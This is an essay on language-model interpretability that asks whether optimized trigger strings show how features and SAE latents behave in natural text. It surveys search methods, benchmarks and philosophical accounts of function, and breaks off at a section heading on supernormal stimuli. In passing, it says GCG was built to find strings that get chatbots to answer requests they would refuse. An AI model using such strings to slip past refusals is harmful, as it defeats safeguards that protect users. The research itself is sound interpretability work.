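# Whether exaggerated off-distribution triggers tell us how a feature behaves in natural text

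## Features, triggers and three meanings of function

Large language models are neural networks that predict text. Interpretability researchers study how these networks arrive at their outputs, and mostly describe the inside of a model in terms of features. A feature is a quantity in the model that they interpret as representing some property of the input, such as that a passage is in French or that the writer is giving an example. To find out which property, they can search a large body of text for the passages where the quantity is highest, or have an optimizer build an input that makes it as high as possible. The optimizer often returns a string that nobody would write, and some of these strings activate the feature more strongly than anything in the searched text. How much they reveal about what the feature does with ordinary text depends partly on empirical facts and partly on what one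 means by "does".

### Tokens, neurons and SAE latents

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates each token's list, drawing on the tokens before it. From the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is the model's internal state at that point.

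The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, a single unit whose output is one number. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) describes how researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2022 and 2023 to explain models neuron by neuron, but got stuck because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons, so each property is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many properties. If that is right, directions in the internal state (weighted combinations of neurons) are better candidates for features than single neurons.

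A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small second network that researchers train on a model's internal states while leaving the model itself alone. From a state z it computes a much longer list h, and then tries to rebuild z from h:

h = ReLU(zW + b)

ẑ = hV + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c, and ReLU turns every negative entry into zero. The quantity that training minimizes is

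‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The squared term is the error of the copy. The other term adds up the entries of h and multiplies the sum by α, which sets how strongly active entries are penalized. The loss is therefore low when a few active entries rebuild each state accurately and the others are zero. Each entry of h is an SAE latent, and its value on a given token is its activation. The hope is that each latent will stand for a single recognizable property, and there is fairly good evidence that latents come closer to this than neurons do, but the training rewards only accuracy and sparsity.

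*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes dataset search as the standard way to interpret a latent. Researchers run the model over a large corpus, record the latent's activation throughout, and read the passages where it was highest. These passages are the latent's top examples, and its highest activation is the dataset maximum. The corpus is typically smaller than the one the model trained on, so the dataset maximum depends on which text was searched. Extending the search can raise the maximum but never lower it.

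A trigger comes from turning the procedure around. If f(x) is the feature's activation on input x, the optimizer looks for

x* = argmax f(x)

over every string of tokens it can reach, whether or not anyone has ever written it. In practice it tries swaps and insertions of tokens and keeps the ones that help, so what it finds is a high point and perhaps not the highest one. Cardoso and colleagues score the result by its activation ratio, the trigger's activation divided by the dataset maximum. Any ratio above 1 means that the optimizer has beaten the whole searched corpus.

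Before the idea was applied to text, *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, used it on image-recognition networks. The method starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The article's main argument for optimization is that it separates what causes a response from what merely correlates with the cause. For example, if every passage about some topic in a corpus is in one language, the passages that activate a latent most strongly cannot show whether it tracks the topic or the language, but an optimizer can vary the two separately. However, optimization generally yields one extreme case, while a dataset search finds examples of weak, middling and strong responses.

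One neuron in the same article illustrates both points. The optimized image showed eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the optimizer had to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves. Fur texture was now the better guess, and real photographs mostly supported it, including one of a spoon with roughly the right texture and color. The first image therefore suggested the wrong description, even though it did activate the neuron.

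### Three ways for an input to be off-distribution

An input is off-distribution when it differs from some reference, and people use the term for at least three kinds of difference. The text may be improbable, the feature's activation may lie beyond its usual range, or the model's overall internal state may be unusual. A trigger can be off-distribution in all three ways, and people discussing triggers tend to conflate them, but each can occur without the others.

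Improbable text is the easiest to measure. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and cross-entropy is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity, the other common measure, is e raised to that average. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, found that 12-token slices of the Pile, a large text collection, have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. They therefore treat a 12-token prompt below 6 as within the distribution. This threshold is generous, because a prompt can meet it and still contain an extremely improbable token. If eleven tokens are at the mean, the twelfth can have a negative log probability of about 31, which corresponds to a probability well below one in a trillion.

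Low probability under a model is also only a proxy for distance from its training data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) gives some reason to care about this proxy. The study used probes, small classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal states whether a statement is true, and all of them got worse as the statements became less probable. The paper checks the proxy on the OLMo models, whose training data are public, and its main findings also held when counts of short word sequences replaced perplexity.

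Improbable text may not activate a given feature. An SAE latent is zero on most tokens, so random tokens will usually leave it at zero. Even gibberish that an optimizer produces to maximize a latent sometimes activates it less than the strongest dataset example does, as Cardoso and colleagues observed with an older search method.

The best example of hardly strange text pushing an activation beyond its usual range comes from a neuron in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B, an openly available model. Thompson and colleagues call it the "example" neuron. It responds to "i.e." and to "for example", and more strongly still to "i.e. for example". Their dataset search did not find that phrase, but a careless writer might type it, and none of its words is odd. Perfectly good prose can have the same effect if the searched corpus is small enough. If a latent tracks a rare word that the corpus lacks, the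 first ordinary sentence containing that word will activate the latent more strongly than anything in the corpus did.

An unusual internal state is harder to pin down, because somebody has to decide how to measure distance between states. A common choice compares a state z with the average μ of a set of reference states:

q(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ P (z − μ)

Here P is the inverse of the reference states' covariance, so the measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and a deviation counts for more in directions where the reference states vary little. By this measure, two features can each be within their normal range and still be an unusual combination. Cardoso and colleagues optimized prompts for two latents at once, one active on text about Marvel films and the other on text about magnets, and obtained a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. They did not measure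 how unusual the resulting state was, so the example only illustrates how such a combination might arise.

*AP-OOD* (2026) provides better evidence that improbable text does not always produce unusual internal states. It compares several measures on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile, by how often a passage from an outside source scores as more unusual than a passage from the Pile. Chance is 50 percent. For Twitter posts, perplexity gives 99 percent and Mahalanobis distance gives 98. For 4Chan posts, perplexity gives 65 percent and Mahalanobis distance gives 35. The 4Chan posts tend to be more surprising as text than Pile passages, but the states they produce tend to lie closer to the middle of the reference set. The measure that the paper proposes gives 88 percent for the same posts, so a claim that an internal state is unusual needs to specify the measure.

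How a group of odd texts can end up near the center is something Saghir (2026) works out in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*. The average squared distance of a group splits exactly into two parts:

average of q = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr(PC)

where ν is the group's own center and C its covariance. A group whose center lies far out can still have a small average distance if its members cluster tightly. Saghir summarized each text by nine measurements of how the state changes from layer to layer, and found this pattern in hateful and ironic tweets. Taking non-ironic tweets as the reference, distance ranked an ironic tweet as the more unusual one only 43.5 percent of the time. A simple classifier that had seen labeled examples got 61.4 percent from the same nine measurements, so the information was there and distance pointed the wrong way. This isn't a general law. Attempts to manipulate a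 model into breaking its rules mostly did score as more distant, and of ten older comparisons five went in the expected direction and five were inconclusive.

Two further results complicate the claim that a trigger's internal state is abnormal. First, length is a serious confounder. One detector in Saghir's comparison separated spam from normal messages 91.9 percent of the time, but only 53.0 percent once the two groups had similar lengths. Triggers are often only 10 or 12 tokens long, so comparing them with full paragraphs may largely measure their shortness. Second, the kinds of unusualness interact. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) measured the rank correlation between perplexity and human judgments of machine-written summaries. It was 0.256 on familiar data and 0.068 on one shifted dataset, so a text's probability is least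 informative about its quality on unfamiliar data, where such a measure would be most useful.

An unusual state can also occur with ordinary text, though the evidence for this is weaker. On the outside source that *AP-OOD* labels "Reports", perplexity scores 48 percent, so the passages are no more surprising than the Pile's own. Mahalanobis distance scores 55 percent on the same passages, and the paper's own measure scores 68 percent.

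### Selectivity, downstream effect and what training shaped

"Function" is similarly ambiguous. A feature's function can mean its selectivity, which is what natural inputs activate it, how strongly and how often. It can mean its downstream effect, which is what its activation changes in the model's later computation and output. Or it can mean what training shaped the feature to do. Interpretability researchers already distinguish the first two meanings to some extent. Shu and colleagues, for example, sort methods for explaining SAE latents into input-based and output-based ones. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about the other distinction, between what a part does and what it is there for.

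*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) gives the classic account of function as causal role. We explain how a complicated system does something by breaking the task into simpler tasks and assigning those to its parts. An assembly line can build a product because each station can do its own step and the steps come in a suitable order. A station's function is whatever it does that figures in this explanation. The heart pumps and also makes a noise, but we call it a pump because pumping, unlike the noise, explains how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body.

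On this view, a part has a function only relative to some ability of the larger system. Cummins says a part can have different functions for different abilities. He even allows that the heart might function as a noise-maker if an account of somebody's psychology appealed to the noise. This restriction is useful for language models because changing a feature's activation will nearly always change something downstream, even if it only slightly shifts the probabilities of a few tokens. To call one of those changes the feature's function, one has to say which ability of the model it helps to explain, such as closing brackets in code or keeping a translation in the right language.

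In the rival tradition, a thing's function depends on its history. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a counterexample. A man grips a live electric pole, and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and the current keeps his grip in place, so by Wright's formula the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. Wright later amended the formula. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander addressed the problem by specifying the process. Roughly, they held that a part's function is the effect for which natural selection favored parts of its type. In the standard example, the function of hearts is to pump because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, while the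 thumping was a side effect.

Defining function by history allows for malfunction, which a causal-role definition has difficulty doing. A pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. If a function were just something a part can do, that gland would not have the function and so could not fail at it. The same problem arises when people say that a strange trigger "fools" a feature. A feature can be fooled only if there is something it was supposed to respond to, and its selectivity and downstream effects alone don't establish what that is.

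Cummins denies that a function explains why a part is there, at least outside artifacts. His example is a stone that falls onto an ancient mosaic and happens to cast a shadow that the locals use to tell the time for centuries. The stone works as a sundial even though nobody put it there for that purpose.

Whether the historical notion of function applies to a trained network depends on how closely training resembles natural selection. Philosophers have not agreed on how close the resemblance must be, but they have been fairly liberal. David Papineau appeals to learning and Fred Dretske to conditioning. Justin Garson argues that it is enough for some structures to persist where others do not, even without copying, which would include selection among connections in a brain. When a model is trained by repeated small corrections, a component can at least persist because of what it contributed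 to earlier predictions. That seems close enough to natural selection to make it sensible to ask whether the historical notion applies.

This meaning of function is awkward to apply to SAE latents, because two training runs are involved. Training on text shaped the model's internal states, and a separate run, with the copying objective given above, shaped the latent that picks out a direction in those states. "What training shaped this latent to do" could therefore mean that the direction helped the model predict text, or only that the latent helped the autoencoder copy states using few active latents, and the second can be true when the first is false. Selectivity can also appear without any learning. Cardoso and colleagues point to earlier work in which correlation-based methods gave plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights.

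A trait can also stop doing what it was originally selected for. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that selection once favored for flight, but flying is no longer their function. For this reason, some philosophers count only recent selection when deciding what a trait's function is. Similarly, a feature that formed early in a model's training because of one effect might have a different effect by the end, or none.

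### The frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving

The standard hard case in this debate comes from an experiment on frog vision. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) placed frogs in front of a metal hemisphere, moved objects over its inner surface with magnets, and recorded from single fibers of the optic nerve. They found four main kinds of fiber. One kind, which they named convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects that moved into view and went on responding after the object stopped. These fibers did not respond to a straight edge passing by. They responded most strongly when the object was about half as wide as the patch of visual field the fiber covered.

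One test used a color photograph of grass and flowers taken from a frog's point of view. Waving the photograph produced no response. Moving a fly-sized object across it with a magnet produced an excellent response, but fixing the object to the photograph and moving the two together produced none. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibers "bug perceivers". The frog's behavior fits these responses. A frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, and it will jump at any moving thing the size of an insect or a worm.

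Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot determine whether the frog's detector is for small, dark, moving things or for food. If flies and small, dark, moving things always occurred together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. The heart's pumping and thumping also always occurred together, but only the pumping kept anyone alive.

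That reply is good but limited, because the frog is a harder case than the heart. As Neander pointed out, both descriptions of the frog's detector name real causes. The detector responded to something small, dark and moving, which helped the frog catch it, feed and leave offspring. Each step helped the detector survive, and none is a by-product like the heart's noise.

Philosophers disagree about which link in the causal chain the frog's signal represents. Neander chooses the visible features, arguing that a frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutrition and that selection can't have favored a sensitivity that never existed. Millikan chooses food, because the systems that use the signal did their job in the past only when there was food to catch. Nicholas Agar combines the two into "small, dark, moving food". Daniel Dennett thinks the lack of a definite answer does no harm, and Papineau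 says something similar of animals without distinct beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves the question open, and it can stay open here.

The point that carries over is that the magnet experiments, though excellent, show only what sets off the frog's detector. A black disk on a magnet sets it off very well, even though it contains no food. We know from other evidence that the frog eats flies and that eating them kept its ancestors alive.

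Neander's position gives triggers only limited support, even though it brings what a detector is for close to what it responds to. Her argument covers responses that past frogs had and that selection favored. A long optimization may instead find a sensitivity that the network has always had but that training never acted on, because no training text activated it. Such a response would be a property of the feature but not something training shaped it to do.

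Lettvin and colleagues also described their naming rule, which is that a fiber measures how much a stimulus has "of that quality which excites the fiber maximally". Anyone who labels a feature from its trigger follows the same rule. However, the 1959 group identified that quality by comparing a large variety of stimuli, including many that produced no response, rather than inferring it from a single peak.

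### Five conclusions one might draw from a trigger

Someone who has found a trigger might want to conclude any of five things from it, each requiring more evidence than the one before. For instance, one of the prompts that strongly activate the "example" neuron contains the fragment "example f.ie."

1. This input activates the feature. Running the model and reading off the number settles it, for this model and exactly this string.

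2. These parts of it are responsible. The test is to replace tokens and watch the activation. Thompson and colleagues did this for several of their prompts, trying 32 substitutes at each position, and in some places a single replacement took the activation almost to zero. For "example f.ie." they think it most likely that the prompt exploits separate sensitivities to "example" and "i.e."

3. The same parts activate it in natural text. This needs passages that people actually wrote. Here it looks true, since the neuron does respond to both expressions in ordinary phrases. It would be false of a trigger whose pieces work only in each other's company.

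4. They are what it mostly responds to there. Now one needs the whole range of the feature's activations on natural text, and how common each level is. Above an activation of 5, the "example" neuron responds almost exclusively to phrases about examples. Up to 5, many other prompts activate it as well. If most of its activations in ordinary use fall in that lower range, its name describes a minority of them.

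5. This is what the feature does for the model. No inspection of inputs can establish this, natural or otherwise. A neuron that is high on "for example" might help the model predict the comma that follows, or make a second "for example" less likely, or have no effect worth mentioning. To find out, one has to change the activation and see what happens to the output, and a claim that training shaped the neuron for that effect would need evidence about the training as well.

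## How optimization drives a feature past the strongest natural text found

The argument that triggers separate causes from mere correlates depends on the optimizer's objective rewarding only activation. Over many changes, a search should keep the tokens that activate the feature, while the others change freely.

Another argument for triggers is that corpora leave out some of the text a deployed model receives. Thompson and colleagues cite the misspelling "exmaple", which strongly activates the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B but which one would have to scan a large dataset to find. Users make plenty of mistakes like this, and a few deliberately attack the model with text unlike anything in a corpus.

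Running a model on single tokens is a way to look for some of the missing inputs with little compute and no optimization. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with every token they took from the vocabulary of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and recorded how strongly each one activated a given SAE latent. An AI agent then described 100 latents, starting either from these results or from the top corpus examples on the public website Neuronpedia. A description scored well if prompts that fitted it activated the latent and prompts just outside it did not. After the agent revised its descriptions, those that began from single tokens scored 88.5 percent and those that began from Neuronpedia's examples scored 91.4 percent. The agent could therefore describe latents without a corpus, but in this test the corpus examples led to slightly better descriptions.

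### From gradients to token swaps

An optimizer can't adjust text in small steps, as it can the brightness of a pixel, because it has to replace whole tokens. Most searches over text therefore build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for finding strings that get chatbots to answer requests they would normally refuse.

GCG relies on a detail of how models read tokens. A model looks up each token's row in a table W. The lookup gives the same result as multiplying W by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else, and unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a derivative. One backward pass through the model therefore yields a number g(p, v) for every position p and every token v in the vocabulary. It is the rate at which the activation would rise if one could mix a little of v into position p. If x′ is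 the prompt x with token b in place of token a at position p, then

f(x′) − f(x) ≈ g(p, b) − g(p, a)

This covers every possible single swap at once. However, the estimate is only reliable for small changes, and swapping a whole token is a large one. GCG therefore uses it only to draw up a shortlist:

1. Start from a prompt of random tokens.
2. Compute the gradient and list the k most promising tokens for each position.
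3. Make a batch of candidates, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a random token from that position's list.
4. Run the model on every candidate, keep the one with the highest activation, and go back to step 2.

The gradient is a fairly poor guide to which token swaps will raise a latent's activation. Cardoso and colleagues took saved searches for 50 latents, generated new swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and recorded which swaps raised the activation. A token's rank only weakly predicted whether the swap would help. The few large improvements did come disproportionately from the top of the ranking, which is probably why the method works as well as it does. The gradient also undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

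GCG always takes the best single swap available, so it can get stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, and where it gets stuck depends partly on chance. Cardoso and colleagues ran three searches from the same starting prompt for each of 50 latents, selected to be mostly difficult. The highest and lowest final activations for a latent typically differed by 20 percent of the dataset maximum. Starting from text the model had generated beat starting from random tokens in 62 percent of cases.

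### Trading strength for fluency

GCG mostly produces gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. Unconstrained image optimization similarly produces mostly noise, which activates the neuron in ways that don't occur in real pictures. *Feature Visualization* arranges the remedies on a spectrum from loose to tight constraints. Tighter constraints make the images more realistic, but they also bring back the misleading correlations in the dataset that optimization was meant to avoid.

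With Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the method that Thompson and colleagues developed, a researcher can choose a place on this spectrum after the search instead of before it. For a prompt t of n tokens, the objective is

L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(m(t₁…tᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)

The second term is λ times the prompt's mean cross-entropy, where m(t₁…tᵢ) is the language model's prediction after the first i tokens and H is the cross-entropy of the next token. The weight λ sets how much activation a prompt must gain to offset one extra unit of mean cross-entropy.

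These are some of the prompts that EPO found for the "example" neuron:

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| appellees were each individually operated - example fo ple, | 6.96 | 8.45 |
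| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |

The last prompt, which is gibberish, has an activation 2.79 higher than the readable first prompt, but its cross-entropy is also 4.20 higher. It therefore scores higher than the first prompt only when λ is below 2.79/4.20, or about 0.66.

EPO keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens each, one for each of eight values of λ spread between 0.1 and 10. In every round it uses GCG's method to make 32 altered copies of each prompt, then picks the best of the 256 copies for each λ. The selected prompts form a frontier, which shows the highest activation found at each level of fluency. Every 30 rounds the search restarts from just one of the prompts, which helps when it gets stuck. After 300 rounds it has tried 76,800 prompts, in about 200 seconds on one GPU.

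The frontier can span a wide range of activations and perplexities. For one neuron in the second layer of Pythia-12B, it ran from an activation of about zero at a perplexity of 42 to an activation of 6.71 at a perplexity above 150,000. The activation had already reached 4.71 at a perplexity of 549, so raising the perplexity beyond that point added less than a third of the final activation.

The fluency term weakens the argument about causes and correlates. In "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", the last few words presumably account for most of the activation. The words about frequency may be there because the model finds them probable in that position, or because they were left over from an earlier version of the prompt and the optimization found nothing better. *Feature Visualization* gives a similar warning about image methods that use a learned model of realistic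 pictures: it may be unclear which parts of the result came from that model and which came from the network under study. A fluent trigger therefore still needs the token-replacement test.

Advocates of triggers also argue that optimization can save time. Scanning a corpus is slow, but one scan serves thousands of features, whereas an optimizer has to start afresh for each. Optimization should therefore be faster for someone who cares about only a few features, though how few depends on the size of the corpus. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) timed both approaches on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. EPO took 932 seconds per target and GCG took 275. Scanning 10 million tokens took 6.3 seconds per target when 512 targets shared the scan, or 54 minutes in total, about as long as three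 or four EPO searches. With a corpus fifty times larger, EPO would be faster even for a hundred features.

### The "example" neuron and the random directions

The most detailed comparison between triggers and a corpus is for the "example" neuron, which Thompson and colleagues label L10.N5. They ran EPO 60 times from different random prompts. Each run's strongest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across all prompts, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5.

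That spread is a problem for anyone who runs the search only once. A researcher whose only run ended at 2.4, well inside the range where the neuron's responses are mixed, might have given the neuron a completely different label and could not have known that the search had failed.

The comparison used the neuron's top 64 examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. EPO's best prompts activated the neuron far more strongly, but many of them were also far less probable as text. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is close to the average for 12-token pieces of the Pile, EPO's prompts still exceeded the corpus examples by 1 to 1.5 units of activation. For this neuron, then, the prompts' low probability as text explains only part of their advantage.

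Much of the rest seems to come from the optimizer stacking two or three ways of introducing an example, as in "ie for example", "for eg" and "so for eged example". Thompson and colleagues, who call these prompts adversarial, infer that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more strongly when more of them are present. The search also found the Spanish "ejemplo" and a run of misspellings, including "Exsample" and "For exampl,". The misspellings seem more useful for understanding deployment text, because people make such mistakes, whereas few would write "so for eged example".

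A trigger can also activate a feature more strongly than any corpus example and still explain very little. The strongest corpus example for L3.N1000, a neuron in the third layer, had an activation of 4.6, and EPO produced prompts with higher activations. These prompts contained words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", list markers such as "1:", and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what these had in common. The neuron is polysemantic even at its highest activations, so finding stronger triggers did not produce a label.

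Their third comparison used 50 random directions at each of seven layers instead of neurons. They measured how closely the model's internal state aligned with each direction, using 1,024 random prompts to put all the directions on the same scale. They then compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. Without any limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest alignments. When they counted only EPO prompts with cross-entropy below 6, the corpus scan tended to find slightly higher alignments.

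The limit made the comparison a little unfair to EPO because it did not apply to the corpus passages, some of which may have exceeded 6. The result is still a useful baseline. Nobody expects a random direction to represent anything in particular, so the result suggests how much an optimizer gains just from being free to leave ordinary text. For the "example" neuron, by contrast, a substantial advantage remained at normal fluency. One possible explanation is that the neuron responds to a few specific phrases, which an optimizer can combine, while a random direction has no comparable phrases. But this compares one neuron, which the researchers had chosen for close study, with an average over 350 directions.

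### SAE latents and two conflicting results

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to address GCG's weaknesses. It starts with a beam search that builds longer prompts from thousands of single tokens, adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeping the 30 best prompts at each step. Some steps insert a token in the middle of the prompt, because ADAPT measures the activation at the last token. If a latent responded only to "foo" and the search could only append, the search would produce "foo foo foo" and never improve the words before the last "foo". The search runs separately on three groups of prompts so that variations on one early success don't replace all the other candidates.

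The main phase then lasts 25 rounds. About half of them use GCG's gradients to choose token swaps, and the others use the model's predictions of which token would fit. The penalty on cross-entropy starts weak and grows after the search has had time to find text that activates the feature strongly.

In a test on 486 SAE latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT found a prompt that activated the latent more strongly than GCG's for 70.4 percent of latents, than EPO's for 78.6 percent, and than that of BEAST, a pure beam search, for 84.0 percent. The latents were chosen to vary in how often they activate, how many different tokens activate them, and how tightly the activation concentrates on one token. GCG did relatively well in early layers and BEAST in the last ones, which gives some support for combining the two.

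Many searches still fell short of the dataset maximum. Cardoso and colleagues recorded each prompt's activation ratio and where the prompt would have ranked among the latent's top 15 examples on Neuronpedia. They counted a search as successful if its prompt ranked in about the top five, so a prompt could succeed without exceeding the strongest natural passage. They compare the hardest cases to searching for a needle in a haystack. If a latent responds to a single rare token, almost every token swap leaves the activation unchanged, and the optimizer has no signal to follow.

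Requiring fluent text made the task even harder. When Cardoso and colleagues added a penalty on improbable text to GCG, heavier penalties led to lower activations on their 50 mostly difficult latents, even though the penalty could have helped by keeping the search out of dead ends full of gibberish.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for optimization. One of its tasks is to activate a given SAE latent with reasonably fluent text. The task covers 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the results here are for 102 of the Gemma latents. Among texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, those EPO produced activated about 95 percent of these latents more strongly than the top examples from Neuronpedia did.

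Two modified versions of EPO did about as well as the original against the corpus, and somewhat better than it in direct comparison. EPO-Assist periodically shows the current prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and adds its variations to the pool. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has another model fill in the text around them. EPO-Inpainting beat the top examples on 97 percent of latents and plain EPO on 60 percent. GPT-4o alone, given the top examples and Neuronpedia's description of the latent, beat the examples on only 17 percent. So writing more text that fits a latent's description is usually not enough to beat the top examples in the corpus.

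The average activation ratios in this study, 3.1 for EPO, 3.6 for EPO-Assist and 3.8 for EPO-Inpainting, are hard to trust. Graham and colleagues divided each activation by the maximum among the corpus examples, so no corpus example should score above 1, yet one scored 35. For at least some latents, the recorded maximum evidently does not match what the benchmark measured on the same sort of text. The win rates are more reliable because both methods' activations are divided by the same maximum, which cancels out when they are compared.

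EPO did well here but poorly in the tests of ADAPT, probably in part because of the choice of latents. Graham and colleagues hand-picked interesting latents, took them only from the later layers and left out the rarest. The length of the search probably matters too. Cardoso and colleagues gave EPO 50 rounds per latent, whereas EPO-Assist consulted GPT-4o only once every 50 rounds, so its searches must have run longer. Optimization, then, looks best on latents that can be activated in many ways, and Graham and colleagues found that the advantage of the modified versions grew with the variety of tokens a latent responds to.

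The fluency limit is also loose. A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, compared with about 400 for the limit of 6 at which the random directions lost their advantage. Human ratings of fluency followed cross-entropy closely in this study, but this only means that cross-entropy ranks texts sensibly. A text near the upper limit can still be very strange.

Some individual cases are good evidence that triggers can correct a label. The top examples for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but optimized prompts naming famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another latent mostly responded to the number "1". The EPO methods found this, but GPT-4o, which relied on Neuronpedia's misleading description, did not.

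### Stronger than which natural text?

The claim that a trigger activates a feature more strongly than any natural text applies only to the corpus searched, and these corpora vary greatly in size. One comparison on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3 million tokens. The corpus for the "example" neuron had 500 million tokens.

The strongest activation found in natural text depends on the kind of text searched as well as the amount. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed corpus of about 19.5 million tokens that mixes formal writing, web text, code and several languages, so that no single domain dominates the maximum. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a feature's maximum activation over a chosen corpus to decide whether the feature counts as active, and tracks which features are active in all four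 corpora it compares.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much an unsuccessful search rules out. Suppose that a fraction p of all token positions in natural text activate the feature more strongly than the trigger does. The chance that N independent positions include none of them is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

If a fraction p of positions exceed the trigger, the chance that a search of N tokens finds none of them falls below 5 percent once pN exceeds 3. A search that finds nothing therefore supports the claim that p is below about 3/N. For 500 million tokens, that limit is 6 positions per billion. Pythia-12B trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so its training data could still contain about 1,800 places where the neuron exceeds the trigger. For 3 million tokens, the limit is one position per million, or about one in every seven or eight novels. The real guarantee is weaker because neighboring positions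 in a passage are not independent.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured how much a larger corpus improves the best match found. The targets here were whole internal states rather than features. They recorded the state of Qwen3.6-27B at 486 points in held-out web documents and searched for other text that puts the model in a similar state. They scored each match by the cosine between the two states, after subtracting an average state from both, so a perfect match scores 1. The best passage in 1.25 million tokens scored 0.497 on average. This average rose to 0.522 with 2.5 million tokens, 0.546 with 5 million and 0.572 with 10 million.

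Each doubling therefore added about 0.025, with no sign of leveling off, as we would expect if matches become exponentially rarer as their scores rise. If the share of positions that score above s is proportional to e^(−s/b), the maximum over N positions is about b ln N plus a constant, so every doubling adds b ln 2, however large the corpus is. The gains must eventually shrink, since a cosine can't exceed 1, but no corpus size in this range was large enough to consider the search finished.

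In the same experiment, every target state came from a real document, so natural text that scores 1 exists for each target. The search of 10 million tokens excluded that document and reached only 0.572. Someone who knew only the search result might have concluded that natural text can't score above about 0.6. Strong natural examples of a single feature should be easier to find, because a feature is much less specific than a whole internal state, but a search could still miss the strongest ones.

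The older optimizers did badly on this task. On 64 of the targets, EPO scored 0.396 and GCG 0.390, and EPO beat the 10-million-token search only 12 percent of the time. The test was somewhat unfair to both, since they had optimized the cosine without subtracting the average state, and each had only one random starting prompt per target. Even so, the results show that an optimizer does not always beat a corpus search.

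De Schamphelaere and colleagues had more success with a different kind of search. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction and write text that activates it. The copy first learned from pairs of directions and real passages. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for how closely the original model's internal state on the new text aligned with the direction. A single attempt scored 0.759 on the same web documents, and the best of 64 attempts scored 0.850. An independent model assigned the texts about the same probability as the real passages. If the corpus search kept gaining 0.025 per doubling, it would need nearly 2 billion tokens to match one attempt, but this is only a rough estimate because the researchers decline to extrapolate beyond 10 million.

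They also tried the generator on 512 SAE latents, which is the closest thing to a test of the usual claim on a large recent model. A single attempt exceeded the strongest activation in the 10 million tokens 14 percent of the time, the best of eight attempts 31 percent, and the best of 64 attempts 46 percent. The median ratio of the best of 64 to the corpus maximum was 0.97. So for slightly more than half of the latents, a fairly small corpus contained text that produced a stronger activation than any of the generator's 64 attempts.

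Most of the worst failures were among latents that rarely activate. For the rarest quarter, the median ratio was 0.37 even with 64 attempts, compared with about 1 for the other three quarters. The generator never activated 6.5 percent of the latents, including some that respond to positions in lists and tables. However, a corpus search is also least complete for rare latents, because 10 million tokens may contain only a handful of relevant passages. When neither method finds much, the ratio may be high only because the corpus was poor, or low only because the generator's search was poor.

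## Supernormal stimuli in animals

By the 1940s, ethologists, who study animal behavior, had found that an animal sometimes responds more strongly to a crude artificial object than to the natural thing it imitates. They call such an object a supernormal stimulus. These cases stand out because altering a natural stimulus usually weakens the response. They are useful for thinking about triggers because ethologists, too, can measure a response precisely without knowing what it is for, and have debated for decades what such responses imply.

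### Rods, eggs and wings

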